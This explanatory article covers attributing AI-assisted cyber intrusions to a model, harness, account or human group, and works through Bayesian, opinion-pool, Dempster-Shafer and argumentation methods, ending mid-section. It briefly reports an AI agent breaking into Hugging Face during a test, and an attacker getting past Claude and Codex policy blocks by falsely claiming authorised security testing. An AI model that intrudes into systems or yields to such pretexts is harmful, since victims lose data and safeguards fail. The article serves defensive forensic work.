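# Identifying the AI model behind a cyber intrusion: what carries over from forensic attribution of attackers

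## Four questions an investigator can ask after an AI-assisted intrusion

Attribution, in computer security, means finding out who or what is responsible for an intrusion, which is a deliberate and unauthorised entry into a computer system. Until recently, investigators were almost always looking for a person, a criminal group or a state. Large language models have complicated this because attackers now use them to write scripts, draft messages and sometimes run most of an intrusion. These models, such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, are programs that produce text and computer code in response to instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a change from asking who is behind an attack to asking what is carrying it out. The search for the person, group or state is called actor attribution, and the search for the language model that produced the code, text or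 actions is called model attribution.

An invented case helps distinguish the questions. Staff at a freight company arrive on a Monday to find their files encrypted, and the specialists they hire recover four pieces of evidence. The first is a Python script, found on a file server, that breaks into the company's remote-login page. Every function in it has a tidy explanatory comment, and the header gives the flaw it exploits a severity score that appears in no public database. The second is a ransom note in fluent English, with an orderly summary of the stolen personal data and the company's legal exposure. The third is a log of about 3,000 commands from a single night. The fourth is a configuration file in a temporary folder, which contains the names of an AI coding tool (Claude Code) and a model (Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models), a reseller's web address and an access key.

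Similar details have appeared in real cases. Google's threat analysts concluded that a model had helped write an attack script, partly from its tutorial-style comments and made-up severity score, according to SC Media's *Google reports first known AI-assisted zero-day exploit in the wild*. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a ransom negotiation in which the attacker produced a detailed analysis of the stolen data, which Sophos strongly suspects a model wrote. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found Claude Code on an attacker's accidentally exposed server, set up to reach an Opus model through a third-party proxy.

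The freight company's investigators can ask:

- Which actor? This is the person, group or state responsible for the intrusion.
- Which model? The source model is the one that in fact produced a given output. The script, the note and the commands may have different ones.
- Which harness? A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory, so that it can act as an agent and work through a task in many steps. Claude Code is a harness.
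- Which account? If a company hosts the model, every request passes through some customer's account.

### Why one answer does not give the others

Tracing an intrusion to those responsible was difficult before language models, and AI adds more points at which the attempt can fail. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the perpetrator at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. Finding the machine may not identify the perpetrator, who may have used a stolen login, and finding the perpetrator may not reveal who gave the order. Lin says that which of the three an investigator should look for depends on what the decision-maker wants to do.

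The configuration file contains the name Claude Code, but the name of a harness is weak evidence about which model wrote the script. DeepSeek's *Using the Anthropic API*, a page of technical documentation, explains how to connect DeepSeek's models to software built for Anthropic's, including Claude Code, by changing the service address and the key. Sophos also found an attacker running Claude Opus 4.5 inside Cursor, another company's coding tool.

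The word "Opus" in the file is better evidence, but it records only which model the attacker asked for, and resellers do not always supply that model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often to people in countries where the official service is unavailable. The paper tested 24 endpoints (a model as offered by a particular service) from three such sellers against fingerprints, patterns in a model's output that help distinguish it from other models. Eleven failed. The paper adds that even a match with some other model supports an identification but does not prove it, because the method is probabilistic. An attacker who buys from a reseller may therefore be wrong about which model they used, so even a full confession would not settle which model it was.

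An access key leads to an account, but the account may belong to a bystander. Sophos reports that brokers trade keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes an attacker who worked through copies of Claude Code taken from other people, including a software developer. If investigators had asked Anthropic who held the account, they would have received the developer's name. Researchers instead found the likely attacker through recovered session logs, which included a request for help with his résumé.

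An investigator can also know a great deal about what an intruder did without knowing which model was involved. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The company recorded more than 17,000 events and could guess at the type of harness, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) listed the model as unknown. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in during an internal test, so there was no criminal group to find.

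### What a model attribution is for

Identifying the model helps investigators find the attacker mostly because it helps the victim work out which company to approach for evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the question of which account was running an agent, describes how the evidence is divided. The victim can observe the harmful actions but not the model calls behind them. The company that hosts the model has logs that tie each call to an account, but it can't see what the agent did in the outside world and has no efficient way to pick out the session responsible. Someone has to combine the two sets of evidence to link the attack to an account.

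The first use of identifying the model is to tell its provider which logs to keep. Providers don't keep records of prompts, outputs and accounts forever. Chocron and colleagues assume only a time-bounded log, and their method relies on giving the provider a narrow time window to search. Lin describes the same problem with internet service providers, which may keep the records linking a customer to an IP address only briefly. If the freight company writes to Anthropic but a DeepSeek model wrote the script, the useful records may expire while Anthropic searches for records it never had.

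A provider that finds the right session can warn the customer, slow the account down or close it. It does not always need the victim's help to do this. In the campaign that Unit 42 investigated, OpenAI's safety systems had flagged and disabled an account before Unit 42 shared its findings. OpenAI believes the account belonged to the attacker.

The provider can also study how the requests got past the model's safeguards and repair them. In the case of the stolen Claude copies, Claude and OpenAI's Codex together issued ten policy blocks across more than 1,000 sessions, and the attacker usually got round them by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. Pasquini and colleagues point out that identifying models and harnesses would also let defenders track the use of particular ones across attacks and test defences against the software they face.

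Liability is harder to determine. *The five-day gap*, Cameron's commentary for law firms on the Hugging Face intrusion, lists decisions that depend at least indirectly on what kind of actor was involved, such as notifying clients and insurers and referring the matter to the police. The victim may have to make these decisions before anyone knows what kind of actor it was. And the model's name only partly settles who is liable. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a chain of responsibility from the developer to the operator who configures the agent, the user who gives it a task, the agent itself, its tools and the final action, and finds no single link that is obviously to blame. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposal for keeping evidence about multi-agent systems, likewise separates what happened from what caused it and from who is answerable.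 In the Hugging Face case, naming the models came close to naming the responsible party because the developer was also the operator, but the name of a model that anyone can rent doesn't show who operated it.

The last use is to trace the person through the account. With the proper legal process, an authority can obtain the account's details from the provider and build a case from there. Stolen keys and resellers make this harder, as noted above. Open-weight models can make it impossible, because their parameters are public and an attacker can run one on private hardware, leaving no provider with a record. The method of Chocron and colleagues does not cover that situation. It does cover open-weight models hosted by a commercial service, but then the hosting service holds the logs and the developer may have none. Some traces also remain on the attacker's machine. Cisco Talos, the threat-research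 arm of Cisco, has collected many prompt logs from machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Such logs do not help a victim who cannot access the machine.

### How evidence changes a probability

No single clue in the freight case is decisive, so a sensible answer to "which model?" is a probability for each possibility. The usual way to calculate these probabilities is Bayes' rule, which needs two inputs.

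The prior is the probability that a candidate has before the investigator considers a piece of evidence. Say the investigators give model A one chance in five of having written the script. As odds, that is 1:4, one part for A against four parts for everything else. The likelihood ratio states how many times more probable the evidence is if A wrote the script than if something else did. Suppose the script deals with errors in an unusual way. The investigators ask A for a few hundred similar scripts and find the habit in 36% of them; in scripts from the other candidates they find it in 3%. The likelihood ratio is 36 divided by 3, or 12. The rule is then a multiplication:

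posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 12 = 3

The posterior, the probability after the evidence, is 3:1 in favour of A, or 75%.

The result depends mostly on how rare the habit is among the other candidates. If they showed it in 18% of their scripts, the likelihood ratio would be 2, the posterior odds 1:2, and A's probability only 33%. For the same reason, the tidy comments in the freight company's script may be weak evidence of which model wrote it. They are good evidence that some model did, because human attackers seldom write such comments. But if most models write them, the likelihood ratio between one model and another is close to 1, and the odds barely change. The same reasoning applies to the configuration file. The more often resellers substitute one model for another, the more likely it is that a file with "Opus" in it would turn up even if Opus did not write the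 script, and the lower the likelihood ratio.

The probability that model A was used also depends on the number of candidates. Pasquini and colleagues test their method on 15 models. If an investigator began with 15 equally likely models, the prior odds for each would be 1:14, and the same ratio of 12 would raise the odds for A to 12:14, a probability of about 46%. A would probably be much more likely than any other single model, but attributing the intrusion to A would still be more likely wrong than right.

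### How to read a test of such a method

The candidate set is the list of actors or models from which a method chooses. Someone has to compile it and have samples from every actor or model on it. Lin notes that a typing rhythm or a fingerprint identifies a person only if a database contains a match. Without one, an investigator can say at most that the same individual was behind two intrusions. Samples are easier to get from public models than from fugitives, because anyone with access to a public model can have it write a thousand more scripts for comparison.

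Closed-set tests assume that the true source is on the list of candidates. If it isn't, the test must still pick a candidate, and will name the wrong one, possibly with great confidence. Open-set tests allow the answer "none of these". Real investigations are open-set. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, one of the models involved was an internal OpenAI prototype that the company never meant to release, so no outsider could have had samples of it.

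Even when the list is complete, a method can often be right and still give bad probabilities. A method is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. A method that picks the correct model in 70 cases out of 100 and assigns 99% probability to every answer is fairly accurate but badly calibrated. That may be tolerable for a detective looking for leads, but much less so for someone deciding whether to accuse a company or combining the probability with other evidence.

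Many of the studies report a score called macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Each candidate model gets an F1 score that combines the share of the method's identifications of that candidate that are correct with the share of the candidate's real outputs that the method finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare model counts as much as a common one. It can differ greatly from simple accuracy. Suppose 90 of 100 scripts come from model A and five each from B and C. A method that labels every script "A" has an accuracy of 90%, but its F1 is about 0.95 for A and zero for the other two, which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.32.

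Investigators of human attackers already have methods for assigning probabilities to a list of suspects when the clues are partial and contradictory. These include opinion pools, which are rules for merging several sets of probabilities into one. The same arithmetic can be applied to AI models. But a human attacker has habits, tools and working hours built up over years and shared with few other people. A model writes for a very large number of users, its style changes on request, and its output may closely resemble that of competing models. Can these methods work for suspected models if model outputs are much less distinctive than a person's habits?

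## How conflicting evidence about an attacker is combined into probabilities

Human attackers leave many kinds of trace, some much easier to fake than others. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes the main kinds, with examples from company reports and court documents.

Attackers need infrastructure, the servers and domain names through which they send commands and collect stolen files. Setting it up takes money and effort, so they often reuse it, and a server that turns up in two intrusions may link them. Shared code in malware, the attacker's own software, can also link intrusions, but code that many criminals use is almost no evidence of a link. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, shared key modules with another program, Duqu. Few people had access to that code, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both programs.

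Malware files also contain details from the computer they were built on, such as time stamps, file paths and user names. These can reveal an attacker's native language or employer if the attacker overlooked them rather than planting them, according to a post published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019). In 2014 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found Spanish slang and Spanish language settings in a spying program called Careto, most of whose servers were in non-Spanish-speaking countries. Rid and Buchanan consider such clues useful but fairly easy to fake.

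Working hours can suggest where attackers are based. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the attackers' control servers were active during business hours in Shanghai and idle at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Attackers elsewhere could imitate that schedule by working nights. The choice of target is another clue. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, while one spying program searched its victims' files for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue".

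Techniques are the ways a group works, such as emailing junior staff to get a first foothold and then opening remote sessions on other machines. The security practitioners Saha (2025) interviewed put more emphasis on understanding an attacker's techniques than on naming the group.

Governments can add intelligence from outside the victim's network. In the late 1990s, US investigators of a long series of break-ins known as Moonlight Maze combined forensic data with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead pictures of suspect buildings, which they checked for new communications equipment. They attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan argue that states with strong intelligence agencies are better at attribution than even highly capable companies, largely because they can draw on such sources.

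### From traces to a suspect

Rid and Buchanan propose the Q model, which organises the questions investigators should ask into three levels. The tactical level concerns how the intrusion happened, such as how the intruder got past the freight company's remote-login page. The operational level concerns what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have carried it out, including how much preparation it took, whether it belonged to a larger campaign and whether an insider helped. The strategic level concerns who was responsible and why. Investigators move back and forth between the levels, since a new suspect may send them back to the log files with a new question. Uncertainty is usually greatest at the strategic level, because a log file may establish how someone got in but rarely contains a motive.

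Rid and Buchanan conclude that no purely technical routine can calculate or fully automate attribution, and they warn that mathematical abstraction can conceal a lack of insight. They prefer the intelligence agencies' practice of expressing judgements in words of estimative probability rather than numbers. Their warning applies to every figure below, because a formula can't make unreliable evidence reliable. But an analyst who writes "probably the Russians" after looking at six conflicting clues has also combined them somehow, and a formula lets a colleague see the method and challenge it.

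The Cyber Attribution Model focuses more on deception. *A Modular Approach to Automatic Cyber Threat Attribution using Opinion Pools* (Teuwen, 2023) describes it as a guide to help investigators avoid being misled by false flags, which are evidence planted to point to someone else. Its designers, Pahi and Skopik, divide the work into two parts. The first reconstructs the attack by identifying the victim, the infrastructure, the capabilities required and the likely motive. The second builds profiles of known attackers from their past operations. Investigators then match the attack against these profiles, and a poor match is a reason to suspect a false flag.

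Pahi and Skopik demonstrated the model on the 2015 attack on TV5Monde, a French television network. The attackers took its channels off the air and posted messages supporting Islamic State on its social media accounts, and a group called the CyberCaliphate claimed responsibility. The claim fitted the political moment, three months after the murders at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, but fitted the technical evidence less well. The attackers had spent more than two months quietly studying the network, and the website that published the stolen data shared infrastructure with APT28, a Russian hacking group. Western intelligence services came to regard the CyberCaliphate as a Russian front.

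In later work, which Teuwen also summarises, Skopik and Pahi asked fifteen security experts to consider five known attack campaigns and score each class of evidence from 1 to 5 by how hard it would be to fake consistently. The experts rated techniques, control servers, cloud services and patterns in domain records as the most trustworthy. They rated phishing messages, malware found on the victim's machines and traces on the dark web as the least. The ranking is plausible, since renting servers involves outside companies, payments and records that the attacker does not control. However, the scores are the opinions of a small group, and nobody checked them against a set of attacks whose perpetrators were known.

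Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes a quite different ranking, used by the security company TrendAI. TrendAI grades evidence with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the link to the attacker. A single IP address, which identifies a machine on the internet, gets a poor D4. A custom-built malware loader gets A2, near the top of both scales. Malware therefore ranks low in the survey and high at TrendAI, and the reverse seems true of infrastructure.

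Much of the disagreement arises because each side was rating different kinds of evidence under the same broad labels, such as "malware" and "infrastructure". These labels are too coarse for an investigator to judge how much weight to give a clue. A history of domain registrations and payments is better evidence than an IP address, because criminals frequently rent and swap IP addresses, while the history is harder to fake. Similarly, a loader that a group wrote for itself and used for years is better evidence than one that anyone can buy.

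### Three suspects and three analysts

Suppose the freight company's investigators have narrowed the human suspects to three criminal groups, Heron, Kestrel and Osprey, and initially consider them equally likely. Three analysts each compare one kind of trace with the groups' past intrusions. The infrastructure analyst finds that 80% of Osprey's intrusions used servers set up like those in this case, compared with 10% of Heron's and 10% of Kestrel's. The malware analyst finds the same language settings as in this case in 80% of Kestrel's programs and 10% of each of the others'. The techniques analyst finds a similar sequence of moves in 60% of Osprey's intrusions and 20% of each of the others'.

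| Evidence | Heron | Kestrel | Osprey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Malware | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Techniques | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each row happens to add up to 1 and the groups start out equally likely, so the figures are also the probabilities each analyst would report after looking at one kind of trace alone. Two analysts favour Osprey and one favours Kestrel. How sure should the company be?

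Bayes' rule extends easily to several pieces of evidence, as long as they are independent in a particular sense: once the investigator knows which group did it, learning one trace must not make any other trace more or less likely. The likelihoods then multiply:

p(a) = c × π(a) × L₁(a) × L₂(a) × L₃(a)

Here π(a) is the prior for group a, each L is the probability of one trace if that group was responsible, and c is the number that makes the results add up to 1. For Osprey, the product is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.048. It is 0.016 for Kestrel and 0.002 for Heron. Dividing each product by their sum gives 73% for Osprey, 24% for Kestrel and 3% for Heron.

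If analysts report final probabilities, each report already includes a prior, so multiplying three reports counts the prior three times. This doesn't change the result if the prior gives every group the same probability. But suppose all three analysts had started by giving Osprey 50% and the other groups 25% each, and had ended with the figures in the table. The calculation must then remove two of the three priors by dividing each group's product by the square of its prior. Osprey falls to 40% and Kestrel takes the lead with 53%, because part of the case against Osprey came from the analysts' prior expectations.

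### Pooling the three reports

Opinion pools combine the analysts' probabilities directly, without using likelihoods. Teuwen traces the idea to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone about groups of people who have to reach a joint decision. In Teuwen's version, software modules take the place of the people. Each module analyzes one kind of evidence, such as domain names, and returns a probability for every known attacker. An investigator can replace one module without rebuilding the rest, and can see how each kind of evidence shifted the result.

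The linear pool is a weighted average:

p(a) = w₁q₁(a) + w₂q₂(a) + w₃q₃(a)

Each q is one analyst's probability for group a, and the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, Osprey's probability is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.6) / 3, or 50%.

The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight:

p(a) = c × q₁(a)^w₁ × q₂(a)^w₂ × q₃(a)^w₃

With equal weights this is the geometric mean. Osprey's is the cube root of 0.048, or about 0.363. After rescaling, it has 49%.

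Teuwen likes a different property in each. When the modules contradict one another, the linear pool's answer becomes less certain, as it should. The logarithmic pool separates likely suspects from unlikely ones more clearly. The Pairing Aggregator, Teuwen's own proposal, tries to get both. It forms every possible pair of modules, merges each pair with the logarithmic pool, and then averages the merged results with the linear pool. In the freight case there are three pairs:

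| Pair | Heron | Kestrel | Osprey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and malware | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Infrastructure and techniques | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Malware and techniques | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

Their average gives Osprey 48%. All four rules put the groups in the same order, but one of them is much more confident than the rest:

| Rule | Heron | Kestrel | Osprey |
|---|---|---|---|
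| Linear pool | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Pairing Aggregator | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Bayes' rule, equal priors | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.73 |

### Why Bayes' rule gives a surer answer

The odds between the two leading groups show the difference most clearly. The infrastructure favours Osprey over Kestrel by 8 to 1, and the malware favours Kestrel by 8 to 1, so they cancel out. The techniques favour Osprey by 3 to 1, so the final odds under Bayes' rule are 3 to 1. The logarithmic pool takes the cube root of the same product, which reduces the odds to about 1.4 to 1. Bayes' rule in effect gives each of the three reports a weight of 1, whereas the pool gives each a weight of 1/3 because its weights must add up to 1 however many reports there are.

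The pool can understate the combined evidence. If all three analysts had independently given Osprey 70% and the other groups 15% each, the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the Pairing Aggregator would all return 70%, as though the second and third analysts had added nothing. Bayes' rule would give 98%, which is correct if the three studied separate evidence, for the same reason that three independent witnesses are more convincing than one.

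Bayes' rule gives badly wrong probabilities if it treats the analysts' evidence as independent when it isn't. Suppose the company hires a fourth analyst, who unknowingly studies the same servers as the infrastructure analyst and sends in the same figures. Nobody has learned anything new, yet Bayes' rule raises the probability for Osprey from 73% to 96%. The logarithmic pool rises much less, from 49% to 58%. Such overlap is common in real investigations. Two security companies may rely on the same leaked file, or an attacker may rent a ready-made kit that includes both the malware and the server settings, so those two clues aren't independent.

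Teuwen suggests using the weights to reduce the influence of dependent evidence. In the example, the two duplicate infrastructure reports should get a weight of one half each and the other two reports a weight of 1. The product then returns to exactly 73% for Osprey. The total weight can therefore lie anywhere between 1 and the number of reports, depending on how much the reports overlap. But somebody has to estimate the overlap, and an attacker's past intrusions may be too few to measure it.

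The linear pool is the right rule for someone who believes that one of the three analysts is reliable but has no idea which. That person should average the three analysts' probabilities, and the result should never be more confident than the most confident analyst, even if all three agree. In a case full of planted evidence, this may describe the investigator's position better than assuming that all three analysts are trustworthy and independent.

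### One very confident mistake

The rules also differ in how much a single source can distort the result. Suppose the malware analyst becomes more certain and gives Kestrel 0.899 and Osprey only 0.001, while the other reports stay the same.

| Rule | Osprey before | Osprey after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 50% | 47% |
| Logarithmic pool | 49% | 17% |
| Pairing Aggregator | 48% | 27% |
| Bayes' rule, equal priors | 73% | 2% |

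When a rule multiplies probabilities, one analyst's near-zero number almost rules out a suspect, whatever the other analysts report. That is appropriate if the analyst is right, but language settings are easy to fake, and an attacker who knew that the investigators multiplied their probabilities would need to fool only one analyst thoroughly. The linear pool limits the effect of such an error because each report has only a third of the weight. The Pairing Aggregator falls in between, since one of its three pairs leaves out the malware report.

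Teuwen intended the pairs partly as protection against false flags, and a test on simulated attacks gave the idea some support. In an illustration with three attackers, two kinds of evidence point to the true culprit and one points to somebody else, and the aggregator splits its answer between the two suspects. The split is a sign that the investigator should recheck the conflicting evidence.

### Leaving some belief uncommitted

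All of these rules require each analyst to divide 100% among the individual suspects, even if the analyst cannot tell two of them apart from the evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory lets an analyst assign belief, called mass, to a set of suspects without dividing it within the set. The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the theory's combination rule in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer built it into a general theory of evidence in 1976.

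Say the working hours fit Heron and Kestrel equally well. An analyst might give a mass of 0.6 to "Heron or Kestrel" and leave 0.4 on "any of the three". An informant's tip might justify 0.5 on "Kestrel or Osprey" and 0.5 on "any of the three". To combine the two, Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and gives the product to whatever suspects the two sets have in common:

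- Kestrel alone: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Heron or Kestrel: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Kestrel or Osprey: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20
- any of the three: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

The result for each suspect is a range. The lower end, belief, is the mass that points to that suspect alone. The upper end, plausibility, is all the mass that does not rule the suspect out. Kestrel's range runs from 0.30 to 1, Heron's from 0 to 0.50 and Osprey's from 0 to 0.40. Three exact percentages would arguably overstate what a company with two vague clues knows.

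When two sets have no suspect in common, Dempster's rule discards their product and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed in 1979 how this can go wrong, using an example about two doctors and a patient that applies equally well to hackers. In the hacking version, one analyst gives 0.99 to Heron and 0.01 to Osprey, and another gives 0.99 to Kestrel and 0.01 to Osprey. Osprey is the only suspect they share, so the only product left is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Rescaling raises this to 1, which makes Osprey certainly guilty even though both analysts thought it very unlikely.

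Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the same numbers, and that answer is defensible. The first analyst gave Kestrel a probability of zero, which means that Kestrel is impossible, and the second did the same for Heron. If both are right, only Osprey remains. But analysts who write zero for a suspect seldom mean that it is impossible, and the rescaling hides a 99.99% conflict that should have made everyone look again. The linear pool would have given 49.5% each for Heron and Kestrel and 1% for Osprey.

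A common fix is to discount each source before combining them. If the investigators move 10% of each analyst's mass to "any of the three", to allow for the chance that the analyst is mistaken, Dempster's rule gives about 47% to Heron, 47% to Kestrel and 1% to Osprey, with 5% uncommitted. This is completely different from the result without the discount. However, the investigators have to judge how large the discount should be, because the theory doesn't specify it.

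### Keeping the contradiction and recording the reasons

Pooling or multiplying probabilities reduces a disagreement to a number, but an investigator may need to know what the disagreement was about, especially if the case goes to court. Argumentation systems store the competing claims, along with rules for deciding when one claim defeats another.

*An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (Shakarian, Simari and colleagues, 2014) describes a system of this sort called InCA, for Intelligent Cyber Attribution, which uses two separate models. The environmental model contains statements about the world with probabilities, such as "this malware came from a computer with English language settings", and these statements must be consistent with one another. The analytical model contains conclusions an analyst might draw, such as "Mojave carried out the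 operation", which may contradict each other. Each conclusion is labelled with the conditions in the environmental model under which it could hold.

One InCA example concerns whether an invented country, Baja, was capable of releasing a certain worm. One argument is that it was, because it invests heavily in mathematics, science and engineering. A counterargument is that it was not, because it has no experience of such operations. InCA ranks arguments based on facts above those based on presumptions, and otherwise it generally ranks the more specific argument higher. In the textbook example, "Tweety is a penguin, so it can't fly" defeats "Tweety is a bird, so it can fly" because it uses more of what is known about Tweety. A defeated argument can recover if the argument that beat it is itself defeated, so the system checks the whole chain of objections and replies.

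Neither argument about Baja is more specific than the other, so they block each other. InCA then goes through every possible combination of background facts. In some, only the argument for Baja's capability applies, so Baja was capable. In others, both arguments apply and the question stays open. The total probability of the clear cases is the lower end of a range, and adding the probability of the open cases gives the upper end. In the example, the result is 0.75 ± 0.25, or 50% to 100%. The range is wide, but the analyst can trace it to uncertainty about Baja's experience and investigate that.

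Shakarian and colleagues also discuss a real dispute about Stuxnet. The security company Symantec found that one of its attack routines was incomplete and concluded that it would not work. Industrial control systems expert Ralph Langner argued that the routine would work if another part of the program generated a missing block of data. InCA would probably have ranked Langner's argument higher because it was more specific. An older version of Stuxnet, discovered later, did generate the block. InCA can also account for planted clues, using a rule that raises the possibility of deception as a counterargument.

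A similar system, described in *An Argumentation-Based Reasoner to Assist Digital Investigation and Attribution of Cyber-Attacks* (Karafili, Wang and Lupu, 2019), resolves conflicts differently, by ranking its rules. Under one rule, whoever claims responsibility for an attack is the culprit. But a higher-priority rule clears anyone who lacks the capability, so a group can't be identified as the culprit just by claiming an attack it couldn't have carried out. The system sorts its rules by the three levels of the Q model. It can also provisionally assume a missing fact, reach a conclusion, and show the analyst which evidence would confirm it.

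*A Formal Approach to Analyzing Cyber-Forensics Evidence* (Karafili, Cristani and Viganò, 2018), an earlier paper by the same lead author, tried ranking the sources. Its example is the theft of emails from the US Democratic National Committee in 2016. The security company CrowdStrike dated the attack to March and April. An anonymous analyst, TheForensicator, dated it to 5 July because the files had moved at about 23 megabytes per second, which the analyst thought required physical access. Another security company, FireEye, said that a remote transfer could reach that speed. If the investigator trusts FireEye more on that question, the argument for physical access fails, and the March and April date stands.

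This makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but the conclusion depends on the decision to trust FireEye. An investigator who trusted TheForensicator more would reach the opposite conclusion about the date by equally valid steps. Systems that only rank rules or sources also don't produce a probability, so they don't show how close the competing conclusions were. InCA does produce one, but someone has to supply the input probabilities.

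### What every rule assumes

None of these methods can name a group outside the candidate set. The freight company's investigators can add "someone else" to Heron, Kestrel and Osprey, but then they need to know how often an unknown group would leave such traces. If they guess 30% for each trace and give all four candidates equal priors, Bayes' rule gives Osprey 52% and "someone else" 29%. Any other guess would change both figures, and there are no past intrusions by unknown groups from which to measure the rate.

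They also need to understand how their sources depend on one another, as the duplicate infrastructure report showed. This applies to argumentation systems too, where two arguments that rest on the same forged file may look like independent support for a conclusion.

The percentages in the freight case come from past intrusions, so they are useful only if the groups still work as they did. Many do for a while, but habits can change quickly after exposure. In 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a Chinese group it called APT1. By Mandiant's account, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level for nearly 160. Attackers learn from mistakes that investigators publicise, as Rid and Buchanan point out, so a profile may start to go out of date as soon as investigators use it to catch someone.

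Finally, the likelihoods must allow for false flags. The malware analyst found Kestrel's language settings in 10% of Osprey's programs. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that a group other than Kestrel would plant those settings on purpose. The probability of finding them if Osprey was responsible is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%, and the same goes for Heron. The clue now favours Kestrel over Osprey by only about 2 to 1, down from 8 to 1, and Bayes' rule raises the probability that Osprey was responsible from 73% to 88%. The 30% is a guess, and past cases are a poor guide to it because the only false flags on record are the ones that investigators noticed.

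## How well the methods identify human attackers and programmers

To test an attribution method, researchers need cases where they already know who was responsible. Few real intrusions meet this condition, so researchers have mostly used substitutes, such as simulated attackers and contests whose organisers recorded who did what.

### Simulated attackers

Teuwen found no good public dataset of real intrusions and so tested the opinion pools on 392,577 simulated ones by 128 imaginary attackers. Eight numbers described each incident, each standing for a group of related clues. Every attacker had its own typical values, which drifted over time. The classifiers, programs that learn to sort cases from labelled examples, trained on the first half of the simulated period. In the second half, each clue had a 40% chance of being a false flag, meaning the simulation replaced it with a value from another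 attacker's past. An average test incident therefore had about three false clues out of eight, and fewer than 2% had none.

Teuwen pooled the probabilities from eight simple classifiers, each using one clue, and compared the results with those of two classifiers that used all eight clues at once. One was of the same simple type, and the other was XGBoost, a much more powerful method that combines many decision trees. The pools generally ranked the true attacker higher than those two classifiers did. The Pairing Aggregator had the highest precision, the share of its identifications that were correct, but the logarithmic pool balanced precision slightly better with the share of incidents it could identify.

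This is good evidence that pooling can cope with many scattered errors, but weaker evidence that it can cope with deception, because the simulation chose each false clue separately. Three false clues would usually point to three different innocent attackers, whereas someone framing a rival would make all three point to that rival. The comparison also favoured the pools, because the large classifiers were trained on data without false flags and so could not learn that a clue might be planted.

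The simulation also generated each clue independently of the others once it had chosen an attacker, so it can't show what happens when two clues come from the same rented kit. Every clue carried some information about who was responsible, which Teuwen acknowledges may not be true in practice. Saha examined the recorded behaviour of real groups in two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK and Malpedia, and found that most had no distinctive pattern.

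Attackers are much more alike in a simulation by Weinberg (2026), in *ARCANE*. The ARCANE system relies on decoy documents, passwords and code with hidden beacons, which contact the defender when an intruder opens them. One contact may reveal little, but the same attacker might become recognisable over several campaigns. ARCANE describes each campaign by 24 measurements, including time zone, tools and use of anonymising services. It then compares a new campaign with each suspect's earlier ones and averages

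similarity × e^(−δd)

where d is the number of days since the earlier campaign and δ sets how quickly old evidence loses weight. A higher average raises the suspect's probability.

Weinberg used published profiles to simulate eight state-backed groups, each running 12 campaigns over 18 months. The 96 campaigns produced 524 beacon contacts. ARCANE identified the right group 30.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A simpler method, which compared each campaign with the group's average past profile, was right 43.2% of the time, although the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

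Weinberg blames the result on skilled groups behaving alike. Two campaigns by the same group had an average similarity of 0.848, and two by different groups 0.802. The gap is narrow, but the simpler method used the same measurements, so ARCANE's formula is probably part of the problem. It turns those two averages into likelihoods of 0.88 and 0.86. If all eight groups start at 12.5% and the age of the evidence is ignored, one such update raises the true group to only 12.8%. The discount for age is also a problem because it lowers the score of any group that has been quiet for a while, however well its earlier campaigns match.

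ARCANE's accuracy also stayed between 20.6% and 25.2% however hard the simulated groups tried to hide. Weinberg infers that defenders can use beacons without worrying about alerting attackers. That inference seems too strong, since accuracy this close to guessing could not fall much further.

### A hacking contest with 20 suspects

*Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues, 2016) tested attribution on attacks by real people, using records from a 2013 contest at DEFCON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In the contest, 20 teams attacked one another's servers while defending their own. All the servers ran the same deliberately flawed programs. The organisers recorded the traffic, which gave the researchers about 10 million attacks with known senders, using about a million distinct exploits (pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw).

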